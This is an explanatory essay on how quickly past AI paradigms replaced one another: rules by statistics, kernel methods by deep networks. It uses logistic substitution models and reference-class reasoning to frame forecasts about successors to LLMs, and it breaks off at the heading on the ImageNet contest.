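# How fast one machine-learning paradigm has replaced another, and what that record predicts

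## What counts as one approach replacing another, and how is the speed measured?

Since the late 1980s, the dominant approach in artificial intelligence research has changed three times. Statistical learning replaced hand-written rules, deep neural networks replaced kernel methods, and transformers replaced recurrent networks. Most large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers. Transformers are now the incumbent, meaning the approach that most researchers and the best-scoring systems use.

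Some people expect another paradigm to replace LLMs in turn. A popular argument holds that general AI is too far off to worry about, because LLMs can never become general intelligence and getting there would take a new paradigm. Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* accepts the premise for argument's sake but rejects the conclusion, since the new paradigm might arrive within a few years. The dispute depends on how quickly better approaches have taken over in the past, and how often people have announced one that came to nothing. The record contains only three replacements, so the answer depends a good deal on what one counts as a replacement and when one starts measuring.

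### The four approaches

A symbolic system runs on facts and rules that people write. A medical expert system, for instance, might hold hundreds of if-then rules that its builders collected by interviewing doctors. The program learns nothing by itself, so people improve it by writing more rules.

In statistical learning, a program learns its behaviour from examples. A simple spam filter counts how often each word turns up in spam and in ordinary mail, then scores new messages from those counts. Kernel methods, the best known of which is the support vector machine, are also a form of statistical learning. They compare a new example with training examples using a fixed similarity function. People still choose which features of an image or a sentence the program uses.

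Deep networks mostly remove the need to design features by hand. They consist of many layers of simple units, and training adjusts the connections in all the layers, so the network learns its own features from pixels or words. A recurrent network is a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward.

The transformer, introduced in 2017, is also a deep network. Its attention mechanism lets each position in a text use information from other positions directly, instead of having it passed along step by step. Training can therefore process a whole passage in parallel, which suits modern chips. An LLM is a large network, usually a transformer, that developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions, reason and act.

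The three changes are nested and differ greatly in size. When statistical methods replaced rules, the field gave up the idea that intelligence consists of knowledge people can write out. Deep networks replaced another family of learning methods, but the field still relied on learning from data. Transformers replaced an architecture within deep learning and kept most of the training methods. Astral Codex Ten compares this to an evolutionary tree, where two methods can share a more or less recent common ancestor. Someone who predicts "a new paradigm" might mean a split at any depth of that tree.

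### A loose use of "paradigm"

The word "paradigm" comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science who published *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1962. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he used it narrowly for an exemplary piece of research that later scientists copy, such as Ptolemy's computations of planetary positions, and broadly for all the theories, instruments and values that a scientific community shares. In normal times scientists solve puzzles inside the paradigm and don't test it. If enough troublesome results pile up, they lose confidence in it, and a rival may replace it. Kuhn held that theories on either side of such a revolution are "incommensurable", meaning that there is no common measure for assessing them.

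Much of Kuhn's account fits machine learning badly. He was writing about physics, chemistry and the other natural sciences, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. AI researchers do have common measures. For example, a judge can score a rule-based translator and a neural one on the same thousand sentences. A new approach can also replace an old one without a crisis, while the old one is still improving. Hall, Jurafsky and Manning, in *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models*, borrowed Kuhn's idea to track shifts of vocabulary in computational linguistics, but granted that he meant it only for very large shifts. In AI, "paradigm" has come to mean, more loosely, a shared approach to building systems: what the system learns, how it learns, and what counts as progress.

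Displacement is the change by which a challenger becomes the incumbent in a field. The field matters because a method can lose its place in one field while it still does well in a neighboring one. Deep networks won the main image-recognition contest in 2012, yet *Exploring Academic Influence of Algorithms by Co-occurrence Network* (2026) dates the sharp fall of the support vector machine in computational linguistics to the years after 2015.

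An incumbent can also survive by absorbing a challenger's useful parts. Researchers began adding attention to recurrent networks in 2014, and this looked like a clear case of absorption for about three years, until the transformer used attention without recurrence.

### Where to start the clock

Incubation is the time from a method's first publication to its decisive result, which is the first public result in which it clearly beats the incumbent on a task the field cares about. Takeover time is the time from the decisive result until most new work, or most top systems, use the new method. Products change later still, and that lag needs to be measured separately.

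Confusing these periods can change the answer by decades. Deep networks took two years to dominate image recognition, counting from their contest victory in 2012 to 2014, when nearly all the leading entries were deep networks. A list in Astral Codex Ten dates the start of modern deep learning to 2010, which makes it four years. The same list dates the multi-layer perceptron, an early layered network, to 1967, which makes it 47. Counting from the first neural networks in the 1950s gives about sixty.

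These figures are all correct, but they measure different periods. Researchers took two years to switch once it was clear which method was better, and the 47 years also include the decades before that was clear. Forecasting how soon LLMs could be replaced requires both numbers, because a brand-new method still has to go through the whole early period, while an old, neglected one may already be most of the way through it.

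Astral Codex Ten puts the product lag at five years, from the transformer to ChatGPT, which it describes as the first commercially successful transformer-based product. That seems too long, since Google was using a transformer in its search engine by 2019. The essay also argues that most of the five years went to scaling up, and that a new method could skip this step because the computing power now exists. That is plausible for a method that runs well on today's chips.

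### What to count

Researchers usually measure how far one approach has replaced another by the new approach's share of papers, its share of top benchmark entries, or its use in deployed products, and each of these measures is biased in a different direction.

Paper counts provide the longest record, but they can also mislead in the most ways. In *Citations Are Late*, Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko (2026) had a language model read the titles and abstracts of computational-linguistics preprints from 2013 to 2022 and judge which architecture each paper relied on. Recurrent models peaked at 43 percent in 2016 and fell to 7 percent by 2022, while transformers rose from zero to 47 percent. Since 47 percent is not "most new work", transformers had not finished replacing recurrent models after five years by that standard. But if only these two architectures are counted, transformers had about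 87 percent, and the replacement had happened long before.

Counting methods that take less work do worse. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues found that the new approach's name appeared in only about a quarter of the papers that didn't use recurrence, though some of those papers were older statistical work that had never used recurrence. A standard citation index was no better as an early warning, because it needs five years of later citations and so could not register a 2017 breakthrough until 2022.

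Papers also mention algorithms they don't use. Wang, Xiang and Zhang (2026), in *Exploring Motivations for Algorithm Mention in the Domain of Natural Language Processing*, classified the sentences in which papers from the field's leading conference name an algorithm. More than half reported direct use. The rest described, compared or improved the algorithm, and description was more common for grammar-based methods than for machine learning. Counting mentions would therefore tend to overstate how much rule-based methods were still used.

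Measuring a replacement also requires deciding which papers belong to which approach. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) charted "connectionist" against "symbolic" research by searching for lists of keywords. The symbolic list includes "expert system", "prolog" and "tree search", while the neural list runs from "perceptron" to "deep learning". Neither list includes support vector machines, so the chart omits the approach that led much of the field between the symbolic and deep-learning periods. A paper that combines a deep network with tree search is counted on both sides. The choice of venues can also create a trend. Hall and colleagues found a huge spike in speech recognition from 1989 to 1994, and traced it to a single series of workshops whose proceedings were in their collection.

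Benchmark entries switch to a new method sooner, because contestants copy the previous year's winner and avoid methods they expect to lose. This makes benchmarks a good early signal, but they can exaggerate a shift, since a method can dominate one task and have no success elsewhere. The organisers' choice of task matters too, because a test developed around the incumbent method tends to favour its strengths.

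Deployed products, by contrast, lag behind the change because replacing a working system costs money. Companies also often don't disclose which methods their products use. Some old methods stay in service because they suit the job. Tax software still runs largely on hand-written rules, but nobody takes this as a sign that symbolic AI is still the dominant approach.

### The Fisher-Pry model

There is a standard curve for turning shares into speeds. Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, proposed it for pairs of technologies that meet the same need, such as margarine and butter. Let f be the challenger's share, so that the incumbent holds 1 − f. The model assumes that the challenger's proportional growth rate depends on how much of the incumbent is left to replace:

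df/dt = k · f · (1 − f)

While f is small, there is plenty to replace and growth is nearly exponential. Near the end few holdouts remain and growth slows. The result is an S-shaped logistic curve, which becomes a straight line when written as

ln(f / (1 − f)) = k · (t − t½)

Here t½ is the date at which the challenger's share, f, reaches half, and k determines how fast that share grows. The ratio of the new share to the old, f/(1 − f), is called the odds. The logarithm of the odds grows by the same amount every year, so in principle two measurements determine the whole curve.

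Suppose a challenger to LLMs accounts for 10 percent of new papers in 2030 and 20 percent in 2031. Its odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25 in one year, so k is ln 2.25, or about 0.81.

| Year | Odds, f/(1 − f) | Challenger's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 2031 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 2032 | 0.56 | 36% |
| 2033 | 1.27 | 56% |
| 2034 | 2.85 | 74% |
| 2035 | 6.41 | 87% |
| 2036 | 14.42 | 94% |

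Going from 10 to 90 percent takes 2 · ln 9 / k, or roughly 4.4/k, which here comes to 5.4 years. Fisher and Pry called this interval the "takeover time", which is different from the time since a decisive result. The estimate is sensitive to errors in the measured shares. If the true share in 2031 was 15 percent, the same calculation gives 9.5 years.

The curve has fitted many industrial substitutions. *Macrodynamics of Technological Change* (Peterka, 1977) reproduces Fisher and Pry's list of 17, with a 10-to-90 time of 58 years for synthetic over natural rubber and 10.5 years for a new kind of steel furnace. The list also includes a forecast that plastics would reach the halfway mark against metal in cars in 1981, ten years after Fisher and Pry's paper came out, but cars are still mostly metal by weight.

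The logistic substitution model's weakest assumption is that once a substitution has gone as far as a few percent, it will run to completion. Marchetti, Nakicenovic and colleagues state this openly in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (1978). They applied the model to about 300 energy cases and sketched a future in which nuclear power reached 6 percent of the world's primary energy by 2000 and kept climbing. Nuclear power did reach about 6 percent, but its share then fell to around 4 percent.

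An even bigger problem is that the model is not useful for challengers that never pass a few percent, which is what usually happens in AI. Marchetti and colleagues concede that it cannot forecast the birth of a new technology. Peterka notes, mentioning airships and airplanes, that a challenger with a negative k dies out in the equation. But nobody can estimate k until there is a run of data to fit.

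Early data also mislead forecasters. *Emergence of Scaling in Complex Substitutive Systems* (Jin, Song and colleagues, 2017) examined how phones, cars, apps and 6,399 scientific fields gained their first users. In 74 percent of the scientific fields, a power law fitted early growth better than an exponential or logistic curve did. Power-law growth starts with a burst and then falls behind an exponential, so a forecaster who fits a logistic curve to the early years will tend to expect too much growth. Wind and solar power also departed from the logistic curve. *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* (Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, 2026) found that their national growth stopped accelerating at about 3 percent of electricity and then continued at a fairly steady pace.

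Researchers disagree about how much to trust such curves. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, regards them as regularities that people mistake for laws, and warns especially against fitting them to young technologies. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, are more optimistic. They fitted a more flexible S-curve to 120 technologies, and their forecasts were typically accurate to within a factor of two, even from a starting point of 5 percent. However, their database holds only mature technologies, so it can show how fast winners spread but not how many candidates at 5 percent go on to win.

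The models can also fail at the end of the curve. *Convex drops in technological substitutions* (Dattée, 2017) describes many cases in which sales of the old technology suddenly fell below the smooth decline that the models predict.

### Forecasting from past cases

There is no curve to fit for a newly announced challenger, but a forecaster can ask how similar challengers fared. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gives an example in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s he was on a team writing a school textbook, and its members guessed that they would need about two more years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had done. The expert said that about 40 percent had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years, and Kahneman's team went on to take eight.

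The comparable teams are a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to forecast from. The 40 percent is a base rate, the frequency of an outcome within that class. In *The outside view*, Collins quotes the procedure from a 2003 article by Lovallo and Kahneman: pick the class, find the distribution of outcomes, and place the new case in that distribution. Kahneman says the textbook forecast was accurate by fluke, and claims only that a well-chosen class gives a rough estimate.

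Choosing a good reference class is the hard part. A class made up of only the three displacements in AI has a success rate of 100 percent, because it includes only replacements that happened. It also needs to include the predicted replacements that never did.

The count should also include challengers whose fate is still open. Statisticians call these cases censored, a term from medical studies, where *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions* applies it to participants who have not had the event being studied by the time observation ends. Suppose that of ten challengers, two have won, five have faded and three are still open. The success rate is 2 in 7 if we leave out the open cases, 2 in 10 if they all fail, and 5 in 10 if they all win. Leaving them out undercounts slow successes, which stay open for years. It is also easy to declare a failure too early, as many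 researchers would have done with neural networks in 2005.

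## How long did statistical methods take to replace hand-written rules?

Speech researchers had mostly given up hand-written rules by about 1990. Computational linguists followed during the 1990s, and Google's translation service dropped them in 2007. That was more than thirty years after the first statistical speech recognisers, but no single field took that long to change.

### Speech recognition

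In the early 1970s most speech researchers thought a machine would need substantial knowledge of language to understand speech, because sounds alone can be ambiguous. The "t" in "butter" sounds different from the "t" in "Tom", and in many American accents "writer" and "rider" sound nearly identical. In 1971 the US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), began a six-year programme on speech understanding. Its systems, including one named HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"), relied heavily on grammar and meaning to resolve such ambiguities.

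IBM set up its own speech group in 1972. Mercer, who joined in its first year, described the system the group started from in a 1993 paper with Church, *Introduction to the Special Issue on Computational Linguistics Using Large Corpora*. Hand-tuned rules turned the sound into a string of phoneme-like labels. A second stage then searched a small artificial grammar for a matching sentence, using a complicated set of hand-tuned bonuses and penalties. The system recognised 35 percent of the test sentences.

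The group then recast the task as a problem in probability. Given an acoustic signal A, the recogniser should choose the most probable string of words W, which by Bayes' rule is the one that maximises

P(A | W) · P(W)

P(W), the language model, is the probability that someone would say the words W. P(A | W), the acoustic model, is the probability that those words would produce the sound A. Suppose the acoustic model favours "Joe is a rider of novels" over "Joe is a writer of novels" by 6 to 4, but the language model makes the second sentence a hundred times as likely. Multiplying the two probabilities for each sentence favours "writer" by about 67 to 1.

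The acoustic model was a hidden Markov model, which moves between states at random and emits labels as it goes. A model of "butter" might have one state for each sound in the word. Each state has one set of probabilities for the next state and another for the labels it may emit. The model is called "hidden" because the recogniser receives only the labels and has to infer the states from them.

A phonologist would handle "butter" by writing a rule that "t" between vowels can turn into a quick tap of the tongue, and then guessing how large a penalty to attach to it. In the hidden Markov model there is no such rule. The "t" state emits the label for a tap with a probability of, say, 0.6, and the label for an ordinary "t" with a probability of 0.3. These numbers come from recordings by way of the Forward-Backward algorithm:

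1. Start with rough guesses for all the probabilities.
2. For each recorded sentence, work out how likely each path through the states is under the current guesses.
3. Count how often each move and each label occurs, weighting every path by its likelihood.
4. Turn the counts into new probabilities, and repeat until they settle.

Two members of the IBM group spent several weeks preparing the initial guesses. With those guesses, the search ran so slowly that it got through only 10 of the 100 test sentences, and it got 2 of them right. After training on a set of 200, the same system got 77 of the 100 right, and after training on a set of 1,070 it got 83.

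The group then began to remove the linguistic knowledge. Without rules for variant pronunciations, the trained system still got 75 sentences right. When the group replaced all the pronunciations with spellings, so that "through" became something like "tuh huh ruh oh uu guh huh", the system still got 43 right, compared with 35 for the original system that experts had tuned. By the summer of 1977 the group had also replaced the rules for segmenting the sound, which raised accuracy from 73 to 95 percent of sentences.

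The artificial grammar had made the language model easy, because the group knew the exact probability of every sentence. Real English was harder. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalls that a linguist on his team promised to "just make a little grammar" and never did. The group settled for trigrams, which predict each word from the two before it. Many perfectly good three-word sequences never turn up in the training text, and a raw count would give them a probability of zero. So the group blended three frequencies:

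P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = λ₃ · f(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + λ₂ · f(w₃ | w₂) + λ₁ · f(w₃)

Here f is a frequency in the training text, and the three weights add up to 1. By 1984 IBM had a recogniser with a 5,000-word vocabulary that ran in close to real time, though speakers had to pause between words.

At Carnegie Mellon University, the graduate students Jim and Janet Baker also built a recogniser on hidden Markov models. Called Dragon, it was part of ARPA's own programme, alongside rivals that used templates and hand-written rules. Jelinek, who led the IBM group, calls Dragon clearly the best of them, but he was hardly a neutral judge, since his group used the same method and later hired both Bakers.

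The wider field took longer to adopt statistical methods. Waibel and Lee, quoted by Church and Mercer, wrote in their 1990 collection of speech papers that rule-based systems had had "only limited success" and that most successful large systems were now statistical. Brill and Mooney likewise write that hidden Markov models displaced knowledge-based systems in the 1980s. Nobody seems to have counted speech papers by year, so 1990 is best read as the date by which the change was over.

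### Computational linguistics

Researchers working on written language were still writing grammars by hand in the late 1980s, and the work did not scale well. According to the National Academies' *Voice Communication Between Humans and Machines* (1994), almost every large grammar came from one person working on it for years.

Statistical methods first clearly succeeded at a modest task, labelling each word with its part of speech. This is difficult because many words can be more than one part of speech. In "The chair will table the motion", "chair" is a noun and "table" is a verb. Hidden Markov models fit this problem well, with the parts of speech as the hidden states and the words as the observed outputs. Bahl and Mercer at IBM had tried the method in 1976, but it caught on only after 1988, when Kenneth Church of AT&T and others published statistical taggers. In 1993, Church and Mercer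 reported that most such programs labelled at least 95 percent of words correctly, which they considered a major improvement on earlier methods.

Hall and colleagues also date the turn to 1988, using much broader evidence. They ran a topic model on about 12,500 papers from the field's main archive. A topic model is a statistical method that treats each paper as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words that tend to occur together. The first run produced 100 topics. They kept 36 that seemed relevant, added 10 of their own by choosing seed words, and used these 46 to guide a second run. Then they averaged each topic's share across all the papers from each year between 1978 and 2006.

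The topic labelled "probabilistic models" began to rise around 1988. Of the ten papers from that year that scored highest on it and on a related topic, six were about speech or had authors who had worked on speech, so people from that neighbouring field seem to have brought in the statistical methods. Only one of the ten appeared at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), while five appeared at COLING, a rival conference. Counting only papers from ACL meetings may therefore date the change slightly too late.

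Hall and colleagues also plotted a classical and a statistical topic within machine translation, and the statistical one overtook the other. This fits the usual history, but the topics are groups of words and don't correspond exactly to methods. The most typical word of the "classical" topic was "japanese", so its decline might partly reflect fewer papers about Japanese. The curves also show each topic's share of the whole literature, not the share of researchers using statistics.

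*Quantifying the shift towards empirical methods* (Sampson, 2005) reproduces the most useful figures for estimating a takeover time, which come from a survey by the computational linguist Julia Hirschberg. She found that no papers at the 1983 ACL meeting were based on a corpus, meaning a collection of real text or speech, compared with 12.8 percent in 1990 and 63.5 percent in 1997. Between 1990 and 1997 the odds rose from 0.147 to 1.74, a factor of 11.9, so k in the Fisher-Pry model is ln 11.9 / 7, or 0.35. The same calculation for the field's main journal gives a much slower change.

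| Venue | Share in 1990 | Share in 1997 | k | Reaches half | From 10 to 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL annual meeting | 12.8% | 63.5% | 0.35 | 1995 | 12 years |
| *Computational Linguistics* | 15.4% | 47.4% | 0.23 | 1997–98 | 19 years |

A fit to only two points proves nothing. The meeting's curve implies about 1 percent in 1983, which passes a rough check. It implies 83 percent in 2000, which may be too low, since Church and Liberman (2021) recall in *The Future of Computational Linguistics* that ACL conferences had very few statistical papers in 1990 and very few non-statistical ones a decade later.

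Bob Moore and Jelinek also each counted the statistical papers at ACL. *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (Church, 2011) plots both counts, which rise so steeply that Church complains there is no longer much room for anything else. Church and Jelinek had both led the statistical revival, but Moore made his count independently, and by 2011 even critics of the shift accepted that it had happened.

"Corpus-based" and "statistical" are close in meaning but not identical. A researcher can use a corpus to check hand-written rules, and some systems were hybrids, such as Eric Brill's 1992 tagger, which used rules that a program had learned from data. The dates of the shift therefore depend on which work is counted. *Between the Booms*, a historical column in Communications of the ACM, places statistical parsing in the mainstream of language research by about 1992, when the curve above puts corpus-based papers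 at 23 percent. Both may be right, if a method can be mainstream well before most papers use it.

Sampson's own count covers *Language*, the leading journal of general linguistics. He classed papers as evidence-based if they cited at least two pieces of observed usage and as intuition-based if they relied on the author's sense of what sounds right, leaving out papers where the distinction didn't apply. The evidence-based share was 71 percent in 1950, fell to a low around 1970, rose gradually until the mid-1990s, and then slipped a little. So the abrupt change of the 1990s was limited to people building language software. The same corpora became available to linguists in general, but their methods changed much less.

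### Machine translation

In 1987 Jelinek's group began applying its speech recognition formula, almost unchanged, to translation. To translate a French sentence F, the program searches for the English sentence E that maximises P(F | E) · P(E), treating the French as a garbled version of an English original. The language model supplies P(E), which is higher for fluent English, and the translation model supplies P(F | E), which is higher when the English accounts for the French words. The training data were the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. If "maison" often appears in sentences whose English versions contain "house", the program raises the probability that one translates the other, so it doesn't need a hand-written dictionary.

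The group submitted its first results to COLING in 1988. An anonymous reviewer wrote that the field had recognised the statistical approach as mistaken by 1950, and that "the crude force of computers is not science." Jelinek remembers this as a rejection, but Hall and colleagues list the paper as appearing at the conference that year.

Commercial translation hardly changed for well over a decade. When Google began offering translation in 2001, it used commercial rule-based software from Systran. Google later wrote in *Breaking down the language barrier* (2012) that the quality "wasn't very good". Meanwhile Franz Och, a researcher on statistical translation, was doing well in yearly tests that DARPA sponsored. Those results led Google to recruit him, according to Xconomy's *Inside Google's Age of Augmented Humanity* (2011).

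In 2005 Google entered the annual translation evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The contest was open to universities, government laboratories and commercial vendors (Och 2005, *The machines do the translating*). Google did well enough that it called the result a major turning point. Its system needed 40 hours on 1,000 machines to translate 1,000 sentences, or 40 machine-hours per sentence, but a year later it could translate a sentence in less than a second.

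Google put its statistical translation system online in early 2006, first for Chinese and then for Arabic. In the announcement, *Statistical machine translation live*, dated 28 April, Och (2006) acknowledged that most of the leading commercial systems still used rules. The blog Google Operating System (2007) reported in September 2007 that Systran still translated every language on Google's service except Arabic, Chinese and Russian. In October Google moved the remaining languages to its own statistical system.

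Users noticed Google's final switch from rules to statistics before its help pages mentioned it. Stoa's *In-house machine translation at Google* quotes an early comparison of translations between English and German that found no clear winner and a lot of garbage from both systems. For that pair, at least, Google seems to have switched before the statistical system was obviously better. It had a good reason to switch, because a system that learns from translated text can improve and add languages without a team of linguists for each one. Google's statistical system lasted about nine years before neural translation began to replace it in 2016.

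### Expert systems and probabilistic reasoning

Outside language and speech, the main rule-based technology was the expert system. Senator's *Implications for AI Research* (2026) puts investment in expert systems at roughly $1 billion in 1985 alone. The best-known success, R1, configured minicomputers for the Digital Equipment Corporation. But expert systems were unreliable near the limits of what their rules covered. They couldn't learn, handled uncertain information poorly, and were expensive to maintain as the world changed. According to *Communications of the ACM*, attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and kept falling until about 1999, though attendance reflects enthusiasm for AI as a whole, not just for expert systems.

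In Senator's counts of paper titles, the date of the decline depends on the conference. By the early 1990s expert systems had disappeared from titles at AAAI, one of the two big AI research conferences. At its sister conference for applications already in use, the word "expert" appeared in 22 of 92 titles (24 percent) from 1989 to 1992 and in 15 of 67 (22 percent) from 1993 to 1996, which is hardly a decline. Companies were still building expert systems after researchers had dropped the subject.

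In research, part of what replaced them was probabilistic reasoning. Some expert systems attached a degree of confidence to their conclusions, but calculated it by arbitrary rules. This can go badly wrong. Suppose a disease affects 1 patient in 1,000, and a rash appears in 90 percent of patients with the disease and 5 percent of those without it. An expert might well write "if rash, then disease, confidence 0.9". The correct probability is

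(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.018

or less than 2 percent. In the mid-1980s the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed Bayesian networks, which carry out this kind of calculation across many connected causes and symptoms. Pearl's book on them came out in 1988. The AI researcher Stuart Russell later said that leading figures from both the logical and the neural-network camps had adopted probability within a few years. The textbook that Russell wrote with Peter Norvig, which gave probabilistic methods special attention, appeared in 1995 and quickly became the standard one.

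This only partly replaced hand-written rules. Probability took the place of certainty, but as Pearl conceived it, human experts still defined how the parts of the model connect, so such a system was closer to an expert system than IBM's speech recogniser was.

### The dates side by side

Three of these fields allow a rough estimate of both incubation and takeover time, as defined earlier. The table omits AI reasoning because no single contest showed that Bayesian networks beat rules.

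| Field | First publication | Decisive result | Most work or systems | Incubation | Takeover time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 1975 | 1975–77, IBM's trained recogniser | By 1990 | 0–2 years | 13–15 years at most |
| Computational linguistics | 1976 | 1988, statistical taggers | About 1995 | 12 years | 7 years |
| Translation, at Google | 1988 | 2005, the NIST evaluation | 2007 | 17 years | 2 years |

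The speech row is the most debatable. IBM's early tests used an artificial grammar, while the field arguably cared about real sentences. Counting instead from the 5,000-word system of 1984 gives an incubation of nine years and a takeover of at most six. The translation row covers only one company. The date for the whole industry would be later, since rule-based products were still common in 2006.

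The total time from first publication to majority varies much less than its two parts do. It was at most 15 years for speech, and 19 for each of the others. This similarity doesn't mean much, because the cases aren't independent (the same IBM group did early work in all three) and a different choice of starting paper would move any of the totals by several years.

### Data, funding and shared tests

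A shortage of data explains much of the delay. In the early 1980s a corpus of one million words counted as large, and by 1993 many sites had hundreds of millions. IBM had a head start because it was rich and because, while preparing its defence against a US government antitrust suit, it had typed up legal documents that came to about 100 million machine-readable words. Universities had nothing comparable. Church and Mercer noticed that in Waibel and Lee's collection most of the knowledge-based papers came from universities, while most of the data-intensive ones came from industry. They suspect that some researchers chose rules because they couldn't afford data-intensive methods.

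The remedy was to share data. In 1987 Jelinek asked DARPA for a large American corpus, and his request led to the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes data to researchers everywhere. Falling computer prices solved the rest of the problem.

Shared data also made results comparable. In 1988 every paper that reported speech recognition results at the field's main technical conference used the same DARPA database, although it had been released only a few months before abstracts were due. When everyone tests on the same sentences, it is hard to defend a lower-scoring system by arguing that its theory is better. In translation, contests of this kind led to Och's hiring and to Google's turning point. The contests weren't independent of the research, though, because DARPA ran or sponsored many of them, and MIT Technology Review's *Repetez en anglais, s’il vous plait* describes it as one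 of the major funders of statistical translation too.

The role of funding cuts is harder to establish. Church argues that the "AI winter" of 1987 to 1993, when AI funding fell sharply, made computational linguists receptive to a modest approach that promised reliable results. The timing fits his own field, where statistical methods began to spread quickly in 1988, but it fits speech recognition poorly, because IBM's trained systems were already well ahead of its hand-tuned ones in the 1970s. The cuts may have sped up the change in computational linguistics, but they can't have been necessary for it in every field.

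### Where rules stayed in use

Many rule-based systems stayed in use under other names. In the 1990s companies sold expert-system technology as "business logic", and rules became central to network security. Database vendors such as Oracle built rule processing into their products. Firms that specialized in expert systems did badly, partly because they sold empty "shells" and left customers to write the rules, which was the expensive part.

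The statistical systems still kept some hand-made knowledge. IBM's later recognisers looked up each word in a pronunciation dictionary, despite the experiment with spelling. Jelinek observed in 2009 that researchers had kept adding linguists' knowledge wherever it fitted.

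## How long did deep networks take to replace kernel methods?

At the main image-recognition contest, one team in six used deep networks in 2012, and the vast majority of entries used them in 2013. Machine translation switched almost as quickly a few years later. But neural networks were decades old by then, and had fallen out of favour in the 1990s when support vector machines overtook them. On tabular data, such as spreadsheets, they didn't take the lead until about 2025.

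### Support vector machines

Neural networks with several layers became practical to train in 1986, when backpropagation became widely known. This algorithm works backwards from an error in the output to find each connection's contribution, then adjusts every connection slightly to reduce the error. Researchers at AT&T Bell Labs used it to train LeNet1, which was for a long time the state of the art in reading handwritten digits.

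Its main rival came from the same laboratory. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) described a way to draw a boundary between two classes of examples. In the simplest case the boundary is a straight line, and the method picks the separating line with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest examples on either side. Only these nearest examples, called support vectors, determine where the line goes.

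A straight line often can't separate two classes of data. Suppose a machine part is faulty when some measurement x is far from zero in either direction. No single cut-off on x separates good parts from faulty ones, but a cut-off on x² does. So one can compute new features from the old ones and draw a flat boundary in the larger space. But for an image of 16 by 16 pixels, a boundary that uses products of up to seven pixel values needs about 10¹⁶ features.

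A kernel is a function K that compares two examples directly and gives the same number as a comparison of all their new features would. To classify a new example x, the machine computes

f(x) = sign( Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b )

Here the xᵢ are the support vectors, yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the class of each, and training sets the weights αᵢ and the threshold b. In effect, each support vector votes for its own class, and its vote counts for more if it resembles x. A common choice of kernel is

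K(u, v) = (u · v + 1)ᵈ

Suppose d = 2, u = (1, 2) and v = (3, 1). Then u · v is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5, and K is (5 + 1)² = 36. The longer method turns each example into six features (1, √2·u₁, √2·u₂, u₁², u₂² and √2·u₁u₂), multiplies the matching features and adds the results, which gives 1 + 6 + 4 + 9 + 4 + 12 = 36. With products of seven pixels, the longer method is infeasible, but the kernel takes hardly more work than before.

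Kernel methods also came with a guarantee. If the boundary separates the training examples without error, the expected error rate on new examples is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in this bound. Cortes and Vapnik trained ten classifiers, one per digit, on 7,300 images from the US Postal Service. When the classifiers used products of seven pixels, they had an average of 190 support vectors each, so the bound was 2.6 percent. None of them misclassified more than 1.5 percent of the test images.

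Support vector machines were also more predictable to train than neural networks. Finding the widest margin is a convex problem, so a search cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, and anyone who solves it for the same data and settings gets the same classifier. Backpropagation starts from random weights and reduces the error step by step, so different runs can produce different networks, some of which may be poor.

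Support vector machines were also accurate. On the postal digits, those with kernels of degree two or higher got between 4.2 and 4.7 percent wrong, compared with 5.1 percent for LeNet1, 6.6 percent for the best two-layer network and 2.5 percent for people. A larger comparison described this kind of accuracy as remarkable because the method used no knowledge of how images are laid out. It would have done just as well if the pixels had been shuffled in the same way in every image. In 1995, Vapnik was confident enough to bet a colleague a dinner that nobody sensible would still be using 1990s neural networks in 2005.

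The support vector machine also took decades to develop. Vapnik had solved the problem of finding the widest margin by 1965, but he and two colleagues didn't combine the solution with kernels until 1992. The version that tolerates errors in the training data followed in 1995. The rise of kernel methods isn't one of the three displacements because neural networks, though popular, had never dominated most of the field.

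### When deep learning began

The incubation of deep networks ended in 2012, if that year's ImageNet contest counts as the decisive result, but its starting date is much less clear.

| Starting point | Year | Years until 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Seppo Linnainmaa's method for computing derivatives, the core of backpropagation | 1970 | 42 |
| Backpropagation for neural networks | 1986 | 26 |
| Convolutional networks trained by backpropagation | 1989 | 23 |
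| Layer-by-layer pretraining | 2006 | 6 |

The year 1970 seems too early, since Linnainmaa wasn't working on neural networks. The case for 2006 is better, because that year Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues showed how to train a deep network one layer at a time. Each layer first learned to model the output of the layer below, without any labels, and backpropagation then fine-tuned the whole stack. This layer-by-layer pretraining revived interest in deep networks but turned out to be mostly unnecessary. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reported that pretraining lowered the error rate on one large speech task by less than one percentage point. It also concluded that choosing the starting weights carefully could save as much training time with less effort. The network that won in 2012 did not use pretraining.

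That leaves 1989 as the most defensible date. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so a pattern it learns in one corner helps it everywhere else. The 2012 winner was a much larger network of this type, which gives an incubation of 23 years. That figure depends on the task. LeNet1 led in digit recognition at the start of the 1990s, so convolutional networks arguably succeeded almost at once on small images and then took two decades to succeed on large ones.

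### The ImageNet contest

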